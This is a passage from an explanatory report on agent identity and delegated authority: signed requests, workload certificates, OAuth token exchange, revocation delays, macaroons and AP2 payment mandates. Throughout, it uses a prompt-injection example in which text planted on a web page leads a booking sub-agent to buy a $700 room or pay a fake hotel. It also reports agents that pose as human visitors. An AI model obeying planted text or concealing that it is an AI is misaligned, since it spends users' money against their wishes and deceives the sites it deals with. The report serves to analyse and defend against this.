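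The operator vouches only for itself. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly, just as a fraudster with a legitimately rented phone number can get the highest level of call signature. Sites may therefore rely on lists of approved operators, which gives some power to whoever keeps the lists. The signature also gives the hotel no evidence of what the traveller wants, and it need not cover the contents of the booking form. In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) compares this to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it.

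Even so, signed requests could spread more easily than signed phone calls, because one operator and one website can start using Web Bot Auth without waiting for anyone else.

### Workload certificates

Inside a company, programs can identify themselves to one another with short-lived certificates. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for this, and its main benefit is that a program needs no password to begin with. When the program starts, a separate service on the same machine checks details such as which software package it came from and which system account it runs under. If these match a rule the company's engineers have written, the service issues a certificate, often valid for an hour or less, with a name such as "hotel-booker". The program presents this certificate to other programs, which check it against the company's signing keys.

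Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines for agent identity and rated only this one as ready for production use. But, as they put it, it authenticates "the container and not the content". The hijacked sub-agent would have kept its valid certificate after reading the planted text, and could have presented it while booking the $700 room.

The hotel is outside the company, so it would also need the company's signing keys and some reason to trust the company's rules for issuing certificates. NIST's current project doesn't address this case directly. As the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may include them. From a hotel's point of view, most customers' agents are external and untrusted.

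### Decentralised identifiers

A *decentralised identifier* (DID) lets parties that share no employer or login provider identify themselves to each other. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many web standards, adopted the format in 2022. The agent or its owner creates the identifier, which points to a public document containing one or more public keys. A website sends the agent a random number, the agent signs it with the matching private key, and the website checks the signature using the public key in the document.

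This proves only that the agent controls the identifier. No one has to approve a new DID, so one person can create thousands. If a hotel blocks a badly behaved agent, the same agent may return a minute later under a new DID. To show anything else, such as which company runs it, the agent needs a separate credential signed by someone the hotel trusts.

In a public comment to NIST, astral100 (2026) recommended adding decentralised identifiers (DIDs) to the agency's project and cited the AT Protocol, which the social network Bluesky runs on, as a working example of agent identity in an open network. astral100 accepted that NIST's preferred standards suit companies and presented DIDs as a complement. DIDs vary in how decentralised they are. Some rely on an ordinary domain name, and the most common type on Bluesky's network relies on a central directory.

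### IDs for individual AI systems

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an ID linked to information about that instance and the system it belongs to. An aircraft's registration works similarly, identifying one particular Boeing 747 and also leading to information about every 747. A hotel might use the ID to check whether the system has a safety certification, an investigator might use it to find out whom to question after an incident, and anyone facing a malfunctioning agent might use it to learn whom to contact to shut it down.

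In the version the paper describes, the deployer attaches the ID and supplies the information in it. The hotel would check that the ID is genuine and belongs to the agent it is dealing with, but would still have to trust the deployer, or an outside certifier, that the information is true. This makes the scheme weakest for people who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, because they are their own deployers and can leave the ID off. A hotel could refuse agents without an ID, but it would lose some honest customers. According to the paper, IDs are most clearly worthwhile where an agent could have a large effect, for instance when it moves money or contacts people.

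Such an ID would give the hotel more information about the particular instance than a signed web request does. But someone would have to maintain this information, and many parties would have to agree on what it should include.

### Copies, changed instructions and variable behaviour

Every method so far shows a connection between an agent and a key, a company or a record. People often also want to use an identifier to predict that an agent that behaved well last month will behave well today. Otsuka and colleagues give three reasons why that inference is weaker for agents than for people.

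The first is copying. Anyone with a model's files can run many copies at once, and anyone with an ordinary key file can copy the key too, so two agents in different countries can present the same identity. A company can prevent its key from being copied by keeping it in a hardware chip that never releases it. The hotel then has evidence of which machine signed the request, but that machine may be running hundreds of copies of the agent.

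An agent's instructions can also change while its name stays the same. A deployer could publish a hash of the system prompt to show that nobody has altered it, but even correcting a spelling mistake would change the hash. The hash would also have stayed the same throughout the $700 booking, because the planted text arrived later, on a web page.

The same model can respond differently to the same input, partly because the software usually picks each piece of text with some randomness. A track record therefore supports only a statistical claim. Suppose an agent has made 300 bookings without a serious error. If its true rate of serious errors were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of such a record, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The record is good evidence against a rate well above 1% but weak evidence against one of 0.5%. Using it to predict future bookings also means assuming they will resemble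 past ones, and an attacker who plants text for the agent to read will try to make them differ. The record may also no longer apply after a model update.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that extending identity systems made for people will not produce adequate ones for agents, and that designers must start again from first principles. NIST takes nearly the opposite view and regards existing standards as the foundation for agent identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) falls somewhere between them. It outlines the resources already available and lists longer-term problems, including identities centred on the agent itself.

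Much of this disagreement seems to depend on what an identifier is for. A car's number plate helps the police find the owner afterwards, even though it doesn't predict how the driver will behave. For tracing an owner, copying is a real problem, but variable behaviour hardly matters. NIST's position looks stronger for a company tracing its own agents. Otsuka and colleagues have a better case when a hotel has to decide in advance whether to trust an agent, or when several agents have passed a task along a chain and no widely deployed standard lets the hotel verify all of it.

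### What organisations and developers do now

Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, and the rest run them on shared API keys (45.6%) or on credentials inherited from people. The figures come from *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a survey of more than 900 executives and technical staff by Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and agents.

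The original survey does not quite support that summary. Its 45.6% is the share of respondents whose agents use shared keys to authenticate to one another. Whether an organisation treats agents as independent identities is a separate question, so an organisation could fall into both groups, and subtracting the two figures from 100% doesn't show how many use borrowed human logins. The answers are self-reported, and Gravitee benefits if readers worry about the results. The survey is reasonable evidence that shared keys are common, which fits what NIST heard from companies, but its figures are less precise than their decimal points suggest.

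Otsuka and colleagues' review also cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 of them for every human one. These include ordinary scripts and background services, so the ratio doesn't show how many AI agents there are, but it suggests that many companies were already managing a large number of machine credentials before agents arrived. Governments have similar problems. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in August the intelligence official Doug Cossa said US government agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

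The best evidence on what agents disclose to outsiders comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). It covers 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants with tools, browser agents and business products, and draws on public documents and correspondence with developers. For 21 of the 30, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. At least six used browser labels and IP addresses that made them look like human visitors. ChatGPT's agent was the only one it found that signed its web requests.

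The index shows that, at the end of 2025, a website could not rely on agents to identify themselves, and would sometimes be wrong if it treated every visitor with an ordinary browser label as human. A missing document doesn't prove that an agent conceals itself, though, and the researchers did not run all 30 agents against test websites to see what each one sent. Developers may also have changed their products since then.

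### What an identifier can reveal

More reliable identification would help the hotel, but it could also let companies build a detailed profile of the traveller. Flanagan wrote about this after an IETF meeting in San Francisco that included a session on tracing how agents use delegated authority. She gives four reasons for identifying an agent: deciding who is liable, giving the agent a more suitable version of the service, keeping out malicious requests, and protecting a business model. These reasons call for different information, and some may not require identifying the agent at all.

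Her main concern is *linkability*, the ability of separate parties to tell that two actions belong to the same person. If an agent presents one permanent identifier everywhere, a hotel, a pharmacy, a landlord and a recruitment site could each hold a harmless-looking record, and a data broker that bought all four could combine them. Third-party cookies already allow similar linking, as the previous section described. A permanent agent identifier could be worse, because a person can delete cookies but may not be able to change an identifier that many services rely on for access.

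How much a signature reveals about a user depends on how many people share the key. If a company signs requests for a million users with one key, a site can learn almost nothing from the signature alone about which user sent a request. But a traveller who runs a personal agent under their own domain signs every request with a key that nobody else uses, so every site they visit can recognise it. People who avoid large companies to protect their privacy could therefore be easier to track than those companies' customers.

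An agent's requests can also expose its user's motives. Someone who looks at several airline websites reveals an interest in flying. Flanagan imagines a person who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No airline needs all of that, but an agent might pass it all on, either to get better results or because a standard for recording the user's intent requires it.

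### A different identifier for each service

One remedy is to give the agent a different name at each service. OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, already allows this for human users. The login provider can combine the name of the website, the user's account number and a secret, and hash the result:

identifier = hash(website, account, secret)

The hotel sees the same identifier whenever the traveller's agent returns, so it can recognise a regular customer or block a troublesome one. The airline sees an unrelated identifier. Without the secret, the two companies can't tell from the identifiers alone that they have the same customer.

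Separate identifiers achieve very little if the agent gives both companies the same email address, card number or home address, because the companies may still use those to work out that they are dealing with the same traveller. A full system would therefore need separate email addresses and card numbers too, which some companies already offer. The provider that computes the identifiers can still connect them all, so the traveller has to trust it more than before.

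This protection makes some kinds of abuse harder to notice. An agent that tries one stolen card at each of fifty hotels looks like fifty unrelated visitors, and the hotels can't pool their records to find the pattern. The provider might find it by monitoring its users' agents, but that would mean more surveillance by the party that already holds the most information. A hotel can still trace a single harmful booking by giving the identifier to the provider, which can look up the account if it has kept its records and agrees to help.

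### Selective disclosure

A credential may contain more than a website needs. *Selective disclosure* lets its holder show some facts and withhold others without going back to the issuer. In one common method, SD-JWT, the issuer takes each fact, such as "name: Maria Lopez" or "may book hotels: yes", adds a random number, computes a hash, and then signs the list of hashes. To prove that it may book hotels, the agent gives the site the signed list together with that one fact and its random number. The site recomputes the hash and finds it on the list. The hash of the name is also on the list, but the site can't discover the name by hashing common names, because it doesn't have the random number that was added.

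The issuer's signature, however, is the same each time. If the agent shows one credential to both a hotel and an airline, they can match the signatures even though neither has seen the user's name. Issuers can prevent this by giving the agent a batch of single-use credentials. More advanced signatures let the agent produce a fresh proof for each site from a single credential, but fewer systems support them.

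The disclosed facts may also identify someone when combined. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that a postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle's 2006 re-estimate was 63%. A request such as "Needs step-free access, budget under $300, arriving Tuesday for one night" contains no name, but in a small town it might describe only one guest.

Selective disclosure can still leave the user traceable. The hotel can keep the signed credential, and the issuer can later match it to an account if it has recorded which credentials it gave to whom. But the hotel can't resolve a dispute on its own if the agent withheld the relevant facts.

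### Authority without a name

Flanagan observes that a service can establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it, as a bus driver does when checking a ticket. The digital equivalent uses a *blind signature*, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s. The issuer signs a token without seeing it, so it can't recognise the token later.

In a version with very small numbers, the issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the power of 7 and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power of 3 and again taking the remainder after dividing by 33, which should give back the original number.

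Suppose the traveller's agent needs a signature on the token 5. It picks a random number, 2, and multiplies the token by 2³ to get 40. Dividing 40 by 33 leaves a remainder of 7, which the agent sends to the issuer. The issuer confirms that the traveller has an account in good standing, signs the 7, and returns 28. The agent divides 28 by its random number, 2, and gets 14. This is the correct signature on 5, because 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The hotel sees 5 and 14, but the issuer saw only 7 and 28. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the issuer's secret.

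In 2024 the IETF published standards for tokens of this general kind, called Privacy Pass. They suit the early part of a hotel search well. The operator of a site that receives thousands of automated requests mainly wants to know that a visitor isn't one of many fakes, and a token can show that the request comes from "a paying customer of this company, within today's limit". An agent might look at forty hotels before booking one, and with these tokens the other thirty-nine need not learn who was looking. The hotel it books will generally still ask for the guest's name.

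Losing traceability matters much more when an agent's actions can harm other people. If an agent with a nameless token removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, as in the Australian case, neither the gym nor the issuer could work out from the token whose agent it was. The traveller can prove a connection to the booking when asking for a refund by revealing the random number 2, which shows that the token 5 came from the request the issuer logged as 7. But a stranger harmed by an agent can't force anyone to reveal the random number behind its token.

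Some anonymous designs still allow tracing under certain conditions. In a *group signature*, any member of a group can sign anonymously, but a designated party can find out which member signed. This design would fit Chan and colleagues' suggestion that only authorised parties should be able to learn a user's identity, for example in a legal action. However, the designated party can always unmask users, and a hacker, a government or a dishonest employee might gain that ability. Splitting it between two organisations reduces this risk but makes every legitimate request slower.

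The requirement could reasonably vary with the action. An agent could compare prices anonymously but would need a traceable credential to spend money or change another person's booking. This would also remove one reason for borrowing logins, since users could let their agent have its own identity without leaving a trail at every site it visits.

A request can reveal the traveller's motives even if it leaves out their name. To prevent this, the agent has to disclose less in the request. It could ask for every flight that arrives before nine and apply the medical and price conditions on the traveller's own device. The airline would then have to handle a broader search, and it couldn't suggest a better option that the agent had overlooked. If the agent chose an unsuitable flight, the airline could truthfully say that nobody had told it about the condition, just as the hotel could about the $300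 limit.

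## How authority passes from a person to an agent and its sub-agents

The $300 limit in the travel example existed only in a message between two agents, but a credential can carry such a limit instead. OAuth, the web's most common system for this kind of grant, lets a person give one application limited access to an account held elsewhere without sharing a password. Users see it when they allow or refuse an app access to their calendar.

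### One delegation, step by step

Suppose the traveller has an account with a hotel group, including a saved card, and wants an agent to make bookings with it.

1. *Consent.* The agent sends the traveller to the hotel group's own login page. The traveller logs in and sees what the agent is asking for, such as permission to search for rooms and book them. The agent never sees the password.
2. *Issue.* Once the traveller agrees, the hotel group's *authorization server*, the program that grants access, sends the agent a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for an access token. The agent must also reveal a random secret whose hash it sent at the start, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
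3. *Presentation.* The agent attaches the token to its booking request.
4. *Check.* The booking system verifies the server's signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient, and compares the request with the token's scope.
5. *Record.* The booking system logs the request, together with the identities in the token.

The model takes no part in the fourth step, so planted text can't change what the token permits, even though it can lead an agent to request almost anything.

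### What the token and the log contain

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way for a token to name both the user and whoever is acting for the user. In the travel example, its main fields might look like this:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iss | hotel-group-login | The server that issued the token |
| sub | traveller-4417 | The person whose authority the agent is using |
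| act | travel-agent-92 | The agent that is acting |
| aud | hotel-bookings | The service that should accept the token |
| scope | search book | What the token permits |
| exp | 14:05 | When the token expires |

To get it, the agent sends the server two tokens, one representing the traveller and one representing itself. The traveller's token can include a "may_act" field that lists who is eligible to act for the traveller, and the server can refuse anyone else.

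If the agent sends only the traveller's token, the new token names the traveller alone, and the result is impersonation. Such a token can still have a narrow scope and a short life, which makes it much safer than a shared password, but it leaves a worse log:

| Log entry | Impersonation | Delegation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 14:03 | 14:03 |
| Account | traveller-4417 | traveller-4417 |
| Acting party | traveller-4417 | travel-agent-92 |
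| Action | Booked room, $700 | Booked room, $700 |

In the OpenID Foundation's paper on agent identity, South reports that services often log an agent's requests as if the user had made them. Many ordinary OAuth tokens name the application that requested them, but thousands of people may use the same application, so the name doesn't identify the particular instance.

Delegation improves the log only if the server issues a token naming both the traveller and the agent, and the hotel records both names. Even then, the entry proves that the traveller had delegated some authority to this agent, but not that the traveller wanted a $700 room.

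### Adding a sub-agent

When the main agent hands the hotel search to a sub-agent, it can ask the authorization server to exchange its token for a new one. The new token lists the sub-agent as the current actor, with the main agent nested inside that entry as a previous actor. A third agent would add another layer, so the token records the chain of delegation back to the traveller.

Jones and colleagues instruct services to base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat the history of earlier actors as information. Suppose the hotel has banned the main agent for abusive bookings. If that agent now works through a sub-agent, the main agent's name will appear in the token, but under the standard the hotel should not refuse the request for that reason.

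In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard allows a list of earlier actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating it across several exchanges. They propose six versions, which differ in how much of the chain a service sees. For example, a company might want to show an auditor the whole chain but hide its suppliers from a hotel.

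Attenuation concerns what each agent may do. Let P(1) be the set of actions the traveller allows the main agent, P(2) the set the main agent allows the sub-agent, and so on. The rule is:

P(k+1) ⊆ P(k)

Every action open to the next agent must already have been open to the one before it. What an agent can actually do at a particular service also depends on the user's own rights, U, and the service's policy, S. Its effective authority is the overlap of all three:

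E(k) = U ∩ P(k) ∩ S

For a spending limit, the overlap is the lowest figure. If the traveller has $1,200 of credit left, the main agent's grant is $800, and the hotel accepts agent bookings up to $1,000, the main agent can spend $800 there. A sub-agent with a $300 grant can spend $300. If the traveller then spends $950 on something else, the remaining credit falls to $250, and so does the sub-agent's effective limit, although its token still permits $300.

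The formula assumes one user. South notes that OAuth was designed for individuals, but companies also put agents in shared chat channels whose members have different access rights, and no widely used protocol handles this. A cautious rule would replace U with the rights that all members share, so that the agent never shows a document to someone who couldn't have opened it. In a large channel, the agent might then be able to use very little.

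### The $700 room with two different tokens

The table compares the original travel example with a version in which the sub-agent's token has its own $300 limit, which the payment company checks. The web page, the planted text and the model are the same in both.

| | Limit in the instructions | Limit in the token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-agent's token | Hotels, up to $800 | Hotels, up to $300 |
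| Effect of the planted text | Sub-agent requests a $700 room | Sub-agent requests a $700 room |
| Payment check | 700 ≤ 800, so payment succeeds | 700 > 300, so payment fails |
| Left in the trip budget | $100 | $800 |

The original version satisfies attenuation because the sub-agent's token permits exactly what the main agent's token permits, and attenuation only rules out permitting more. The sub-agent gets less authority only if someone decides to restrict its token.

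Zhou and Zhang describe the same failure with email. A user allows an assistant to send one summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly but then issues a credential that means only "may send mail". The mail service can check that credential correctly and still let the summary go to Bob. Zhou and Zhang propose testing whether the approved policy permits every effect that the credentials and checks allow. The $800 token fails this test before the sub-agent has done anything, because it allows a $700 booking that the main agent's instructions forbid.

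The wording of the limit also affects how much a hijacked sub-agent can spend. If the token permits up to $300 *per booking*, the sub-agent can book three rooms at $233 each, for $699. A limit on the total prevents this, but the payment company then has to keep track of what the sub-agent has already spent, because the token doesn't record it.

### Budgets that several agents share

The same problem arises when an agent divides its work. Suppose the main agent gives one sub-agent up to $500 for a hotel and another up to $500 for flights. Each grant is smaller than $800, so each satisfies the attenuation rule, but together the two can spend $1,000.

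The usual remedy is to reserve money before spending it. If the balance is $800 and the hotel sub-agent reserves $500, the flight sub-agent's request for $500 fails because only $300 is left. Checking the balance and reserving the money have to happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise both sub-agents could read a balance of $800 at the same moment and each reserve $500.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from the company ChainIT that builds payment authority around such reservations. The system first reserves the amount, then issues a credential that works once, for one exact transaction. If the payee, amount or destination changes after approval, the credential no longer matches. The agent can prepare a payment but never holds the account credentials or the final power to execute it. The scheme would suit a company paying invoices with known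 payees and amounts better than an agent still comparing hotels.

Network failures make it harder to track spending against a limit. If the hotel doesn't answer a $280 booking request in time, the sub-agent can't tell whether the booking succeeded. Conventional software repeats the request with the same reference number, and the hotel ignores the duplicate. An agent might instead try another hotel, which can't recognise the booking as a repeat. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend keeping a record of the unresolved request and treating the $280 as possibly spent. The traveller's agent would have only $20 of its $300 available until the first hotel confirmed whether the booking had gone through.

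### Withdrawing authority from a running agent

A service can check many tokens without contacting the server that issued them, because the signature and expiry time are in the token. This is fast, but if the user withdraws the grant, the service will keep accepting the token until it expires.

Suppose the sub-agent starts work at 14:00, and at 14:12 the traveller sees something strange and revokes its access. The services it uses don't recheck tokens with the issuer.

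| | 60-minute tokens | 5-minute tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest token issued | 14:00 | 14:10 |
| That token expires | 15:00 | 14:15 |
| Access remaining after revocation | 48 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Average, if revocation comes at a random time | 30 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Token requests per agent per hour | 1 | 12 |

If the hijacked sub-agent sends one unwanted request a minute, 48 requests pass the token check in the first case and three in the second. A limit on total spending would cap the financial loss in both cases, but it wouldn't stop the sub-agent from reading private messages or cancelling other people's bookings.

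Tokens that expire sooner put more load on the issuer. If they last five minutes, an outage at the issuer would stop every agent within that time. Short lifetimes also help less against a fast agent, since one that sends 100 requests a second could send 30,000 in five minutes. South suggests limiting the number of operations as well as the time, so that a token might permit one booking and then stop working.

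Passing authority along a chain of agents can undo the benefit of short-lived tokens. As Jones and colleagues define it, a token exchange is a one-time event that leaves no lasting link between the old token and the new one, and revoking the old token does not by default revoke the new one. If the main agent uses a five-minute token at 14:10 to get the sub-agent a 60-minute token, the sub-agent can continue until 15:10.

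The delay can be even longer when a second organisation's server hasn't been notified of the revocation. With 60-minute tokens, the sub-agent could exchange its token for a new one at 14:59 and keep working until 15:59, an hour and 47 minutes after the traveller tried to stop it. With five-minute tokens, an exchange at 14:14 would extend its access only to 14:19.

Services can avoid most of this delay by checking the token with the issuer at every request. But each booking must then wait for the issuer's reply, and the issuer learns which services the traveller's agent visits. The issuer can instead notify services when a user revokes a grant, using a standard such as the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, but this helps only with services that subscribe to the messages and act on them. In October 2025, South still considered revocation across chains of agents largely unsolved.

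Revocation must be more selective when a sub-agent serves several people. If the traveller and a colleague use the same hotel sub-agent, the traveller's revocation should not cut off the colleague. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that records who delegated to whom as a network of links. When the traveller revokes authority, VERA removes the traveller's link but keeps the sub-agent's access to a resource as long as another independent path of authority remains.

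Revoking authority, even immediately, doesn't recall a request the sub-agent has already sent. If the request went out at 14:11 and the hotel confirms it at 14:13, the traveller has a booking, and cancelling it requires the hotel's cooperation.

### Asking for something more precise than "book"

An OAuth scope is traditionally a list of words, such as "search book", whose meaning each service defines. There is no standard word for "hotels in Lisbon, up to $300 in total, refundable". In 2023 the IETF published Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that lets an application ask for permission as structured data, with separate entries for details such as the type of action, the location, the amount and the payee. The consent screen can show these details to the traveller, and the server can copy them into the token. The hotel and the agent still have to agree on what each entry means.

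Structured permissions can also include information about an agent's limitations. South and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a text-only agent to help with a diagnosis. The agent logs in with the doctor's ordinary credentials, so the medical portal treats it as able to use the whole record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can't process the video and recommends a diagnosis from the text alone. It includes a standard warning, but the doctor overlooks it. If the agent's credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

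*Transaction tokens* help protect a request after a service has accepted it. A hotel booking might pass through separate programs for room inventory, loyalty points and payment. If one of them is faulty or under an attacker's control, it could alter the price or the customer's name. In *Transaction Tokens*, Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026) propose that a central service inside the company issue a signed token for each transaction, containing the user's identity, the purpose and the important details. Their example is an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares, with a token that lasts six minutes. Each program passes the token on unchanged, so the next one can detect an altered quantity.

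Every transaction token also has a unique number. If all the programs log it, an investigator can reconstruct the path of a booking. A program can reject a token whose number it has seen before, which stops an attacker from reusing a captured token. Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that this check is not always practical, for instance when several copies of a program run at once and don't share their records.

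These tokens were not designed for a chain of agents whose authority shrinks at each step. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts them by having the central service issue a replacement whenever one agent hands over to another. The replacement updates the agent's context information but keeps the original "sub" and "act" fields, so those fields alone would not show which later agent made the booking.

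### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Exchanging a token requires a live connection to the server. With *macaroons*, a format that Google researchers published in 2014, the holder can add restrictions without contacting anyone. The issuer starts with a secret and computes a short code, or tag, from the secret and an identifier for the grant. Each restriction then produces a new tag from the old one:

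t₀ = H(secret, "grant 8841")

t₁ = H(t₀, "at most $800")

t₂ = H(t₁, "hotels only, at most $300")

H is a keyed hash, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The main agent receives t₁ and the first restriction. It adds the second restriction, computes t₂, and gives the sub-agent t₂ with the full list of restrictions. To remove the $300 limit, the sub-agent would need t₁, which it can't work out from t₂. The issuer knows the secret, so it can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody has removed a restriction.

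Only a party with the secret can check a macaroon in this way. A newer format called Biscuit uses public-key signatures instead, so a hotel could check a token without being able to create one. In both formats, the sub-agent can add further restrictions for a sub-agent of its own without contacting the issuer.

This convenience makes it harder for the traveller to revoke access. The issuer may have no record of the sub-agent's token, because it played no part in creating it. It can reject every token that descends from grant 8841, provided that services check with it, but revoking only one sub-agent's access requires more record-keeping.

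### Signed purchase mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, applies similar ideas to shopping. Its first version used the Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate described earlier. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* reorganises them into a *Checkout Mandate*, which covers what the agent buys, and a *Payment Mandate*, which covers how it pays. Each can be open (containing conditions for a future purchase) or closed (referring to one specific purchase).

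If the traveller is present, they approve the final booking and sign closed mandates directly. The more interesting case is a purchase in the traveller's absence. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying two concert tickets near the stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. For the hotel, the process would work roughly as follows:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the traveller wants. The traveller confirms this on a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved, and signs two open mandates. One might require a refundable room and the other a total of at most $300. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
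2. The agent finds a room, and the hotel signs the exact terms of the offer.
3. The agent signs closed mandates that refer to the hotel's offer and presents them together with the traveller's open mandates.
4. The hotel checks the offer against the checkout conditions. The company that holds the traveller's card details separately checks the payment conditions before it releases anything.
5. The hotel and its payment processor return signed receipts.

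With these mandates, a booking for a $700 non-refundable room should fail two checks. The hotel would find that the room isn't refundable, assuming both sides support such a condition. If the hotel skipped its check, the card company would still find that $700 exceeds the $300 limit.

Dividing the information between the two mandates also protects the traveller's bargaining position. A hotel that could see the $300 limit might offer its $240 room for $299. AP2 allows the budget to go in the Payment Mandate, which the hotel need not see. The traveller loses this protection if the hotel processes its own payments, which the protocol allows.

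The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it does not define how the main agent in the travel example could turn an $800 mandate into a $300 one for its sub-agent. The traveller could sign a separate $300 mandate for the sub-agent's key, but would have to know in advance how the main agent planned to divide the budget.

The second concerns repeated use of a mandate. To stop an agent from approving several purchases with one permission, the specification forbids it from presenting an open mandate again until it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. The shopping agent is responsible for following this rule, although the specification also treats it as a potential attacker. A card company would be wise to keep its own list of mandates that have already been used for a purchase.

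### What is in use and what is still a draft

| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| OAuth access tokens | Published standard, in very wide use |
| Token exchange with "sub" and "act" | Published standard since 2020, optional for services |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Published standard since 2023, with uneven support |
| Macaroons and Biscuit | Open formats with working software, outside the main OAuth standards |
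| Transaction tokens | IETF working-group draft, close to submission for approval |
| Rules for chains of agents | Proposals by individual authors |
| AP2 mandates | Version 0.2, with sample code and further standards work under way |

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has taken over standardising AP2. AP2 also works with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for how shops and shopping agents communicate. UCP specifies where in an order each mandate goes.

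Banks and card networks may not see these mandates yet. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, was still developing a way for companies in a card payment to learn what a consumer had authorised an agent to do. Merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange this information today. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, likewise said it was unresolved who is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone would confirm it.

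All these mechanisms also work only if the agent uses a channel that accepts them. If the agent uses the hotel's ordinary website in a browser where the traveller is already logged in, it never has to present a token of its own. The hotel could adopt every standard in the table and still receive the $700 booking that way.

### Chains that cross organisations

Inside one company, a single server can issue all the tokens, every program can recognise its signature, and one team can decide what "book" means. South considers existing OAuth methods effective in this setting.

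The travel company's agent might instead pass the hotel search to a specialist agent run by another firm. The hotel then receives a token from an issuer it may never have dealt with. It has to decide whether to trust that issuer, work out whether "lodging.purchase" means the same as its own "book", and confirm that neither company enlarged the grant. Transaction tokens don't help, because a service must reject one that comes from outside its own group of systems. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) observes that existing standards provide useful parts but no consistent way to represent who is acting for whom across organisations.

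The connections between agents and tools can also break the chain. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting models to outside tools and data. South recounts that MCP originally had no authentication and that its developers added OAuth after user feedback. OAuth covers the agent's connection to an MCP server, the program that offers the tool. The server then has to log in to the actual service, such as a customer database, often through custom code. If it uses one shared key for all its users, neither the traveller nor the agent will appear in the database's log, even if the first token named both.

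A company can put a *gateway* in front of an older service that doesn't understand agent tokens. The gateway checks the detailed token and then contacts the service with the simple key the service expects. This is a sensible way to introduce delegation without replacing everything at once. But the gateway becomes the last place where anyone can enforce the $300 limit, so any request that bypasses the gateway also avoids the limit.

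### When the token is valid and the action is wrong

Even if every system enforces the $300 limit correctly, an attacker can still plant text that recommends a $290 room at a hotel that doesn't exist, with payment to the attacker's account. The payment succeeds because the sub-agent has a valid token, the amount is within the limit, and the category is "hotel".

Security researchers call this a *confused deputy*, after a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. He described a program that had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission told the program to save some output there, and the program overwrote the bills.

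*Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a comment to NIST from the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes tying permission to a purpose. A person would declare what a task is for, and the system would authorise only actions that fit. Planted text could still influence the model, but it could not add a new purpose. This would stop a hotel-booking agent from emailing the traveller's contacts. It would be less effective against the fake hotel, because paying $290 for a room fits the declared purpose.

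Another response is to track where information comes from. Among the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, ToolFence checks the source of sensitive values before an agent uses them, and CaMeL separates the planning of a task from the processing of untrusted data. Such a system could require the payee's account details to come from a trusted hotel directory, which would block the fake hotel. But the traveller also wants the agent to find good hotels on the open web, and the system would also block a small guesthouse missing from the directory unless someone approved it.

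It may help to delay granting payment authority, since the sub-agent doesn't need it while comparing hotels. The sub-agent could start with a search-only token, and the main agent could issue a payment token for one named hotel after the search. Text planted on a comparison page could still influence which hotel the sub-agent recommends, but it couldn't make the sub-agent spend money during the search.

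An agent can also make a poor choice without any attacker. If the traveller had set only price and refund conditions, the token would allow the agent to book a refundable $295 room two hours from the conference, and the signed record would correctly show an authorised purchase. Adding "within two kilometres" would prevent this, but writing down every condition that matters could take longer than booking the room.

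Published support for these designs consists more of arguments about how they work than of measurements. FAI says that intent-based authorisation has shown near-perfect resistance to prompt injection on standardised benchmarks, but its introduction gives no figures. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) offers three security proofs for its identity system, including one on enforcing time limits on delegated authority. A proof like this can show that a service following the rules will reject an expired grant, but not how often real services follow the rules or whether an agent with an unexpired grant will use it well.

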